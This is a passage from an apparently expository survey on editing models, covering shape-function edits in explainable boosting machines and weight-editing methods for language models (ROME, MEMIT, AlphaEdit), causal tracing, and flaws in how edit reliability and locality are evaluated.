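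Koklev suggests reconsidering a constraint if it reduces predictive performance as much as a reversed one does. This is sensible when the recorded outcomes are a good guide to the decision. In the pneumonia data they are not, so this test would flag as a mistake the medically sensible rule that asthma must not lower the predicted risk.

### Terms that compensate for each other

Deleting a term after training relies on the first fit having divided the effect correctly between the features. This may not hold because training fits all the shape functions together, and one function may be correcting an error in another.

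Suppose a hospital measures every patient's temperature with two thermometers that almost always agree, and each extra degree should add 0.2 to the risk score. A model with a coefficient of 1.0 for one thermometer and -0.8 for the other gives nearly correct predictions. An editor might delete the negative coefficient because it seems to mean that fever is protective. The model would then add 3.0 to the risk score of a patient three degrees above normal, instead of 0.6. Refitting the model without the second thermometer would give the correct coefficient of 0.2.

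The coefficients are the same as in the asthma example, but here refitting is the better correction because the second thermometer was only balancing the first, whereas the effect of asthma was something the editor wanted to exclude. An editor needs to know what the features measure to tell these cases apart.

The test with the duplicated column suggests that EBMs are more likely to share an effect between copies than to give them large opposite coefficients, but it was only one test on simple artificial data. An editor can check a real model by refitting it once without the suspect feature and comparing the other graphs with the originals. If a feature's graph changes a lot, that feature was sharing the suspect feature's effect or compensating for it.

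### Patterns that remain in interaction terms

An interaction term gives a pattern another place to remain after an edit. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that an additive model can move effects between its single-feature functions, or main effects, and its interaction terms without changing any prediction. For two yes-or-no features coded as 0 and 1,

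(x1 OR x2) = x1 + x2 - (x1 AND x2)

A model with an "OR" interaction and no main effects computes the same function as one with two positive main effects and a negative "AND" interaction, but someone reading their graphs would describe the two models very differently.

Interactions can mislead an editor who looks only at main effects. In another invented example, 10% of patients in each of two equally large age groups have asthma. The main effect of asthma is -0.1. An interaction between asthma and age adds -0.2 for patients with asthma under 65 and -0.6 for those aged 65 or over. The asthma graph shows only the -0.1, but the total effects are -0.3 for the younger group and -0.7 for the older group. Deleting the main effect still leaves effects of -0.2 and -0.6.

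Lengerich and colleagues solve this by "purifying" the interactions before anyone interprets them. An interaction between two features is a table with a row for each value of one feature and a column for each value of the other. Their algorithm changes this table without changing the model's predictions. It subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the main effect for that feature value. It does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. It then moves the average of each main effect into the baseline.

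In the example, the averages for patients with asthma are -0.4 in the interaction and -0.1 in the main effect. Purification adds them together, so the asthma graph now shows patients with asthma scoring 0.5 below the others. The next table shows how much asthma changes a patient's score after different edits, compared with a patient of the same age without asthma.

| Edit | Under 65 | 65 or over |
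|---|---|---|
| None | -0.3 | -0.7 |
| Delete the main effect as fitted | -0.2 | -0.6 |
| Purify, then delete the main effect | +0.2 | -0.2 |
| Delete the main effect and the interaction | 0 | 0 |

If the model is purified before the edit, the edit removes asthma's average effect, but older patients with asthma still get lower scores than other patients their age. Removing the effect entirely requires deleting the interaction too. InterpretML has one command that removes chosen terms and another that removes a feature along with every term that uses it. Because interactions also carry a feature's effect, its documentation recommends that users who need a feature to be monotone everywhere exclude all interactions containing it. Giving every patient the same value for asthma, as in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, would also remove the effect, because it fixes the value in both the main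 effect and the interaction.

EBMs reduce but do not eliminate the problem by fitting main effects first and using interactions only for the remaining error. Lengerich and colleagues trained an EBM to predict deaths in intensive care. Purification hardly changed the age graph, but it substantially changed the graph for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions. An editor working from the original graph would have seen only part of that feature's main effect.

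The purified graph also depends on how common each combination of values is, because the averages are weighted. Lengerich and colleagues compared weights based on the training data with uniform weights and a mixture of the two. In models of reoffending trained on COMPAS data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, the choice of weights noticeably changed the strength of the main effects. A model that makes the same predictions could therefore have a different asthma graph at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

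### Different graphs from the same data

The choice of fitting algorithm also affects what an editor sees. Chang and colleagues compared algorithms on ten datasets and found that four of them, including EBMs and an older method based on smooth curves called splines, differed in average AUC by less than 0.2%, but their graphs could still differ. On the COMPAS data, the spline model showed a strong effect of race. A version of the EBM that greedily chose the most useful feature at each step showed almost none, although its AUC (0.745) was close to the spline model's (0.743).

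Chang and colleagues think stronger, correlated features had absorbed the effect of race in the greedy model. An editor would find almost nothing to delete in the race graph, and the effect would remain in the other features' graphs. The standard EBM of the time avoided much of this by training on each feature in turn. According to InterpretML's documentation, the software has used some greedy steps by default since February 2024, which may change the graphs. Chang and colleagues made their comparison before this change, so it does not show whether the current mix of the two methods hides effects similarly.

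Some algorithms fit curves that are too smooth to show a mistake that an editor needs to see. In one intensive care dataset, doctors usually had not measured how well healthier patients' lungs were supplying oxygen to the blood, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The EBM showed a sharp drop in risk at 332, which an expert could recognise as an artefact. The spline model was too smooth to show the drop, so it bent the whole curve between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk for patients in that range.

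But a sharp feature in an EBM's graph may come from the algorithm. The same model's blood pressure graph had dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attributed to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. When they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The features at 175 and 225 are therefore weak evidence for the treatment explanation, though it may still be right.

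### Comparing an edit with other accurate models

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to check whether the data support a particular shape. They approximate the set of all additive models whose loss is close to the lowest achievable, within 1% in their main examples. This loss includes penalties for large coefficients and for graphs with many steps.

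They treat each model as a list of coefficients ω, with one coefficient for each step in each graph, and describe the set as an ellipsoid around a central model ω_c:

(ω - ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω - ω_c) ≤ 1

The matrix Q describes how far the coefficients can move, separately and together, before the loss becomes too high. In the thermometer example, the ellipsoid would be long and narrow. The coefficients could change from 1.0 and -0.8 to 0.1 and 0.1 with little drop in accuracy, because their sum would stay at 0.2. Changing only one of them by the same amount would take the model outside the set.

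When a user requests a new shape, the program checks whether the resulting model lies inside the ellipsoid. If it does not, the program finds the closest model that does, measured by the sum of the squared differences between the two models' coefficients.

Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that predicts diabetes. Its blood pressure function generally decreased but jumped at about 60. They first asked for a function that decreased throughout, and the program found one inside the set in 0.04 seconds. They then tried to remove the jump by raising the step to its left. That model was outside the set, and the closest one inside kept a small jump. Setting the steps on both sides to the same level also produced a model outside the set, and the closest one inside had a small step up.

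These results show that a decreasing function is compatible with the data, but that some hand-drawn versions exceed the 1% limit. The first search could also adjust the other features' functions, so correlated features could compensate, as in Caruana's argument about constraints. An editor who accepts a model from such a search should therefore check how the other graphs changed.

An editor can also use the set to judge whether a strange pattern is worth explaining. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 models for the intensive care data and looked at a sudden dip in the oxygen function near 330. The dip appeared in 7,012 of them, and in some of the others the function jumped upwards instead. They think this was because the bin contained only about one in 8,000 patients. Chang and colleagues had attributed a drop at almost the same value to filled-in measurements, which should have put many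 patients at that value. The two teams may have prepared or divided the data differently, so an editor would need to check the records before choosing an explanation.

Zhong and colleagues point out that GAM Changer does not guarantee that an edited model will still perform well. Their own method limits the loss on the training data, which is a drawback when the recorded outcomes are misleading. If correcting the asthma pattern pushed the pneumonia model's loss over the limit, moving to the closest model within the limit would restore part of the pattern.

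For a small group of patients, the limit may hardly restrict the editor. In the earlier calibration example, 100 of 1,000 patients had asthma and the asthma entry was -0.45. Setting that entry to zero would raise the average prediction loss by about 0.2%, and setting it to +0.4 would raise the loss by just under 1%. Both values are within the limit, so the editor would still need medical judgement to choose between them.

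## Editing a fact in a neural network's weights

To change a fact in a language model, an editor has to work out which weights to alter and by how much. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes a single fact by adding a computed correction to one matrix of weights, and many later weight-editing methods build on it.

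### Keys and values in a transformer layer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden state by adding two contributions to it:

h_new = h_old + a + m

The contribution a comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. In the GPT models that Meng and colleagues edited, attention uses only earlier tokens, so a token's hidden state cannot depend on the words after it. The contribution m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately.

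The MLP turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, k, and then multiplies k by a weight matrix, W, to produce m = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of facts, with k as the key and m as the value. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key would represent the tower, and the value would contain some of its properties, such as being in Seattle.

The layer uses the same weights in W to compute the values for all subjects, so W has no separate entry for the Space Needle, whereas an EBM's lookup table has one for each input. In GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight model that Meng and colleagues mainly studied, one such matrix has about 10 million weights.

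### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

To decide which matrix to edit, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same sentence. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the program records every hidden state. In the second run, the program adds random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run uses the same noise, but the program replaces one hidden state with its recorded value from the first run. The effect of that hidden state is

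effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) - P(Seattle, with noise)

A large effect means that the restored state carries information the model needs for the answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. They then restored the contributions of the MLPs and of attention separately at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring the MLP contributions raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token.

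Individual facts can depart from the average pattern. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player".

### Computing the edit

Suppose an engineer wants GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. Researchers often test editing methods with false facts because the unedited model is unlikely to give the new answer already. ROME first computes a key for the subject, k∗. It runs the model on short texts that begin with different random words and end with "Space Needle", then averages the keys at the last token of each text.

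The program then looks for a value, v∗, that would make the model answer "Paris". It does this by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that also trains networks. Here the weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts only a trial vector z, which it substitutes for the MLP's output at the subject's last token. It minimises

L(z) = average of [-log P_z(o∗ | x_j + p)] + D(P_z(· | p'), P(· | p'))

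In this formula, o∗ is the new answer, p is the sentence to complete, and x_j is one of the random beginnings. P_z gives the model's probabilities with z substituted, and P gives the original ones. The first term is small when "Paris" is likely. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, to measure how much z changes the probabilities of the words that follow p', "The Space Needle is a". It penalises a z that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

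Finally, the program changes W so that the key k∗ produces the value v∗. Many matrices would do this, and ROME chooses the one that fits the existing keys k_i and values v_i as closely as possible:

minimise Σ ‖W'k_i - v_i‖², subject to W'k∗ = v∗

The solution is

W' = W + (v∗ - Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

W' is the edited matrix, and v∗ - Wk∗ is the difference between the subject's new value and its current one. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the existing keys, so it describes the directions in which those keys mostly lie. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Nobody has a complete list of the keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that W' maps k∗ exactly to v∗.

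The formula follows from standard constrained least squares. If W already fits the existing keys and values as well as possible, the best edited matrix satisfies

(W' - W)C = Λk∗ᵀ

for some unknown column Λ. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Substituting this into W'k∗ = v∗ then gives Λ = (v∗ - Wk∗)/(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The update is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row. It can still change all 10 million weights in the matrix, so the edit is small only compared with the whole network.

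Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts, inserting them one at a time. The edited GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one for nearly every original prompt and for 96.4% of the rewordings. But an edit works in only one direction. After an engineer changes how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in", the model can still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with "the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

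### How much of the edit reaches other keys

The update formula also gives the effect on any other key, k. Multiplying the change in W by k gives

W'k - Wk = (v∗ - Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The last fraction is the share of the edit that applies to k. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 only when k∗ᵀC⁻¹k is 0.

In a small invented example, each key is two numbers and each value is one number. Let W = (2, 1), and let the edited key be k∗ = (1, 0). Its value is 2, and the editor wants to raise it by 3, to 5. If C is the identity matrix, which treats all directions equally, the update adds (3, 0) to W and gives W' = (5, 1). Another subject, which the editor did not mean to change, has the key k = (0.6, 0.8). Its value rises from 2.0 to 3.8, which is 60% of the change made to the edited key's value.

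Using a realistic C reduces the leak to common keys. Suppose the Wikipedia sample contains many keys pointing in the direction of k, so that C = I + 9kkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The leak to k falls from 60% to about 9%. But the key (0, 1), which the first version of the edit did not affect, now receives -64% of the change. The formula protects common directions partly by allowing larger changes in rare ones.

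A shape function avoids this problem. One could write each of its bins as a key with a 1 in the bin's own position and 0 everywhere else. These keys would not overlap, so C would be diagonal and an edit to one bin would not leak into another. Keys in a network, however, can overlap, as features do in superposition.

The leak formula applies only to the output of one matrix. Later layers process that output nonlinearly, so a 60% leak might leave another subject's answer unchanged or replace it completely. Researchers have to question the edited model to find out which, and their tests find side effects.

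The edit also affects other prompts about the same subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle was designed by", the model processes the name before the rest of the sentence, so the key at "Needle" is the same. ROME therefore changes the value for both prompts, so it has to find a v∗ that later layers will turn into "Paris" only when the prompt is about location.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this often fails. In one example, Liu and colleagues edited a model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". The edited model also gave "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". All nine methods they tested failed on negated prompts like this one. They think the edits mainly link the last token of the name to the new answer and make little use of the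 surrounding words. This is plausible because "not" comes after the name, so it cannot affect the key there.

### What the person making the correction sees

The person making the correction only states a fact as a subject, a relation and a new answer. The program then computes k∗, v∗ and the new weights. The person never inspects the component, and doing so would not help much, because people cannot tell what an edit will do from a list of more than a thousand numbers without individual meanings.

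The physician who edited the sepsis model could judge whether the shape of each graph made medical sense and see which children a change would affect. A historian who corrects a date in a language model can judge whether the new date is right, but cannot see which other people have keys close to the edited one, or whether the old date was part of a wider mistake. The historian supplies the new date, and the formula and the Wikipedia sample determine how the weights change.

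### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time. If an engineer in the earlier example edits k∗ and then edits k, 60% of the second change leaks back to k∗ and spoils the first correction. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to make thousands of edits together. Its update for one matrix is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

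Here Δ is the change to W, the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the facts to edit, and the columns of R are the changes their values need. C₀ describes the existing keys, as C does in ROME, and is scaled by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. The formula includes all the new keys at once, so it accounts for the overlap between them.

MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together, so unlike ROME, it doesn't force each new value to be exact. In the example with a single edit and C₀ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT adds (1.5, 0) to W instead of (3, 0). The edited subject gets 50% of the needed change, and the key k gets 30%. Giving less weight to C₀ would bring the edit closer to its target but increase the leak.

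MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, on the grounds that smaller changes to each matrix are more robust. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first uses gradient descent to find the hidden state that layer 8 should produce for each subject. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current state and this target, and runs the model again to measure what remains. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remainder, layer 5 a quarter of the next remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If each layer supplied its share exactly, all six would contribute equally.

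Meng and colleagues tested this on 10,000 real facts. GPT-J gave the right answer for 26.4% of them before editing and 96.7% after MEMIT. After ROME was applied to one fact after another, GPT-J gave the right answer for 21.0%, fewer than before editing.

### AlphaEdit: avoiding directions already in use

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead remove the part of the update that would affect the old ones. They collect the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection matrix P, which satisfies PK₀ = 0. An update of the form ΔP then has no effect on those keys:

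(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the example, suppose the editor wants to preserve the value for k = (0.6, 0.8). The only direction at right angles to k is (0.8, -0.6), so the update has to be a multiple of it. Adding (3, -2.25) to W gives W' = (5, -1.25). The edited key now has the value 5, as required, and k keeps its value of 2.0. However, the value for (0, 1) changes from 1 to -1.25, because that key was not on the list of keys to preserve.

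The next table shows how much each method changes each key's value in this example, as a percentage of the change that the edited subject needs.

| Method | Edited key (1, 0) | Other key (0.6, 0.8) | Other key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, all directions treated equally | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| ROME, (0.6, 0.8) common in the sample | 100% | 9% | -64% |
| MEMIT, all directions treated equally | 50% | 30% | 0% |
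| AlphaEdit, (0.6, 0.8) preserved | 100% | 0% | -75% |

The AlphaEdit row leaves out two terms from the full method. One penalizes large updates, so in practice the edit is slightly inexact. The other protects facts edited earlier.

If the editor tried to preserve both of the other keys, the edit would be impossible because no direction would remain. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so more directions are available. But Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and the keys of so many facts are likely to have at least a small component in every direction. The program therefore treats a direction as free if the preserved keys have very little component in it, measured by an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01. This threshold makes the protection approximate in practice, even though the equation above is exact.

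Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main scores on the three models that Fang and colleagues had used. They point out that the guarantee covers only the sampled facts and depends on finding the right token for the subject. In their tests, the protection weakened after about 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven on newer models, which they attribute to differences in architecture.

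### Learned editors and added memories

Some methods replace the explicit formula with a second network that predicts how to change the weights. In MEND, this network takes the gradient for the new fact, which is the direction ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights, and transforms it into an update. An older method, KE (Knowledge Editor), also predicts updates from the new fact. Once trained, such a network can produce an edit quickly, but Liu and colleagues argue that it generalises poorly to new facts and may need retraining that takes a lot of compute.

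Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and keep the corrections in an added memory. SERAC stores them outside the model and handles related questions with a separate set of parameters. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, stores each correction as a written statement. When a question arrives, LightEdit searches for related statements, uses a classifier to select the relevant ones, and adds them to the prompt. It also lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. If the classifier finds nothing relevant, the model answers as before.

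With an added memory, locality depends on how well the program recognises relevant questions rather than on how much the keys overlap. A person can also read LightEdit's stored statements and delete one, which is impossible with a ROME update. However, the model itself still contains the old fact, and the program has to search the memory for every question.

### Whether tracing finds the best place to edit

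ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Meng and colleagues supported this choice by applying ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest average effects.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the idea that tracing shows where a model stores a fact. If it does, facts with a stronger tracing effect in a layer should be easier to edit there. For 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative in layer 6 (-0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. Across the nine layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME inserted the new answer, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

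One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored rewordings and neighbouring facts, and when they used another model, another dataset and another method of localization. They also tried tasks that should suit tracing better, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

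They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, because each layer adds its contribution to the same hidden state. If so, tracing would show which states carry a fact in the original model, but edits in several other places might change the fact equally well. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLPs and the subject's last token.

Tracing can also place the same fact in different layers depending on how the sentence is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20 for different wordings. An engineer who traced only one sentence could therefore edit a different matrix depending on its wording.

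A simpler approach is to use one layer for all facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact in every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer overall. The single layer usually did almost as well. In one of the hardest tests, which used biographical text and GPT-2 XL, the accuracy of the new answers was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best single layer, and 0.69 with a layer chosen by causal tracing.

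Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also developed a shortcut that compares the gradients for the old and new answers in each layer. The layers it chose mostly gave better edits than those chosen by causal tracing, though tracing still did better than random choice. This is compatible with the finding by Hase and colleagues, since tracing may identify a reasonable region of the network without predicting which facts will be easy to edit there.

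The relationship between tracing and editing success also varies between kinds of model. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right, found a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of one model but a much weaker one in another.

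Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide but argue that other kinds of localization can help. Tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it may pick out components that put a fact into words and miss those that look it up. Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict athletes' sports from the hidden states, in order to find the layers that look up those facts. They chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply, then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers so that the model would give a different sport.

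Edits to the lookup layers generalised better to multiple-choice questions, a new format, where the edited models chose the new sport more often than models edited elsewhere, by over 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the lookup layers recovered only about 20% of the old answers, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. Hase and colleagues had mainly measured whether an edit produced the new answer. An edit's location can have little effect on that result but still affect how thoroughly the edit replaces the old fact.

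A successful edit is also weak evidence of where the model stored the original information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined 16 attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that earlier researchers had linked to truthful answers. A simple intervention improved truthfulness more at these heads than at random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for each location, random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads they chose at random, five were as effective as fine-tuning across all the attention layers. They studied truthfulness and attention, not individual facts and MLPs, but the same problem applies to ROME. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris shows that changing W can change the answer, but the model may have been using other layers to recall Seattle.

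## What weight edits change besides their target

Researchers question the edited model to find out which answers a weight edit has changed, and usually score it for reliability, generality and locality. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give this test item for an edit about the photographer Grete Stern.

| Score | Question to the edited model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
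| Reliability | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generality | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | 1859 |

Each score is the proportion of such questions that the edited model gets right, but researchers define a right answer in different ways. Some require the whole answer to match, while others give partial credit for each matching token. For CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, the usual rule is only that

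P(new answer | question) > P(old answer | question)

A model that gave the new answer a probability of 2% and the old one 1% would pass, although it would nearly always output something else.

An unedited model can also score well on some of these tests, so a high locality score means little without the reliability score. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* reports that an unedited model scored 28.5% for reliability on ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions, and 100% for locality, since nothing about it had changed. GRACE, a method that stores corrections outside the original weights, got the same two scores, so it had corrected almost nothing.

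### Tests that give away part of the answer

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Many editing tests use teacher forcing, which replaces each token the model generates with the correct one before the model generates the next. Suppose the right answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model starts with "Illinois". The test counts one mistake and supplies "Massachusetts", which makes "Institute of Technology" the obvious continuation. The model can then get three of the four words right, although without help it would have named the wrong university. These tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model would have added.

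Yang and colleagues tested edits under conditions closer to ordinary use. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong, so the unedited model scored zero by design. The edited model then wrote its whole answer without help, and a second language model judged it. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods succeeded on average 38.5% of the time after a single edit, compared with 96.8% on the same questions under the usual test. GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), which also adds a memory, lowered the average. ROME succeeded on 58.5% of the questions and MEMIT on 55.2%.

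Yang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the questions. The table shows their results, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
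| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

Yang and colleagues attribute most of the inflated scores to teacher forcing and the cut-off. In this sequence, removing the cut-off lowers ROME's score by 23 points and removing teacher forcing lowers it by 8, though a different order might change these figures.

Some answers that failed without the cut-off are worse than others. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it, so a reader would still learn the right answer. Another model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which is nonsense. The 38.5% therefore combines edits that failed to add the new fact with edits that added it but left the model unable to finish a sentence properly.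 Both are problems for anyone using the model.

### Why locality scores miss damage

The question about a London clock tower has nothing to do with Grete Stern, so it is an easy test of locality. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) studied side effects at different distances from the target. It generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions about topics related, closely or distantly, to 584 starting topics, then tested eight methods of unlearning, which try to remove a body of knowledge from a model. All eight did the most damage close to the target and less farther away. Unlearning is a different task from changing one fact, but if weight edits behave similarly, questions chosen at random will miss most of the harm.

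Locality tests can also miss large changes in the answers to the questions they include. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that many tests compare the edited model's answer with a fixed answer in the dataset, when they should compare it with the model's own answer before the edit. They put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. Under teacher forcing, its score was nearly the same on the questions it had answered correctly (40.6%) as on those it had got wrong (37.6%).

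CounterFact tests locality differently. Suppose an edit changes one person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The test then prompts the model for the employer of someone else who works at the Illinois institute. The model passes if it still gives that institute a higher probability than the Massachusetts one, even if its answer is now a third university.

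Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after editing, with no reference answer. For a question q, let S(q) be the k tokens that the original model considers most likely to come next, and S*(q) the same list for the edited model. The score is

overlap = (number of tokens in both S(q) and S*(q)) / k

An unedited model scores 100% by definition. The next table compares this measure, with k = 1, to the usual locality scores after 2,000 MEMIT edits.

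| Dataset | Usual score before editing | Usual score after editing | Questions with the same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 89.3% | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| ZsRE | 38.6% | 43.3% | 46.0% |

On ZsRE, the usual score rose after editing, even though the most likely next token had changed for more than half of the questions. Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of MEMIT's protection for existing keys by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, the usual score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the overlap ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. A researcher who looked only at the usual score could conclude that weaker protection does almost no harm.

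The new measure also has a weakness, because it uses only the first token after the question. If the model used to begin with "Hugo" and now begins with "The actor Hugo", the first token has changed even though the fact is the same. Overlap measures how much an edit has disturbed the model's behaviour, but it probably overstates how many facts the model has lost.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, measured changes across the full distribution of possible next tokens. They studied edits made by fine-tuning a single weight matrix. Ordinary training keeps pushing the new answer's probability towards 100%, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the other tokens have to lose probability. Nothing in the training objective controls which of them lose it. KLOD stops pushing once the new answer reaches a set probability, 85% in the main tests, and penalises changes in the proportions among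 the remaining tokens. For each token v other than the new answer a, these proportions are

q(v) = p(v) / (1 - p(a))

In an invented example, a model assigns a 90% probability to French as a person's native language, 6% to German, 2% to English and 2% to Italian. An edit raises English to 85%. If the edit keeps the other three languages in their old proportions, French gets 13.8%, German 0.9% and Italian 0.3%. An edit that swapped the French and Italian figures would get the same reliability score. Jeong and colleagues argue that such unwanted shifts accumulate over many edits and spread to unrelated questions.

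They compared KLOD with an ordinary fine-tuning method, LocFT-BF, after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Locality here means agreement with the unedited model's predictions.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Divergence on unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 10.1 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 1.1 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' predictions. The two methods have almost the same reliability, but LocFT-BF changed nearly every unrelated prediction. KLOD had better locality but still changed more than half of them, and its generality was lower. When Jeong and colleagues raised the target probability to nearly 100%, KLOD's generality rose to 62.4% and its locality fell to 19.5%.

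### Negated and true-or-false questions

The usual tests also never check whether the edited model gives the new answer when it should not. Liu and colleagues checked this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by adding "not" to the original prompt. They tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100, and counted how often the model gave exactly the new answer. The new answer is right for ordinary prompts and wrong for negated ones. For example, after the earlier edit that changed Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, "English" is wrong when the prompt asks what her native language is not. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

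| Dataset | MEMIT, ordinary prompts | MEMIT, negated prompts | Range of all nine methods, negated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 66.9–76.7% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.0–88.6% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 52.4–64.9% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 4.2–8.2% |

They also reversed the test by editing the model with negated sentences. After MEMIT edits of the form "is not English", the model answered "English" to 81.5% of the ordinary prompts in Multi-CounterFact. The word "not" therefore made little difference in either the edit or the question.

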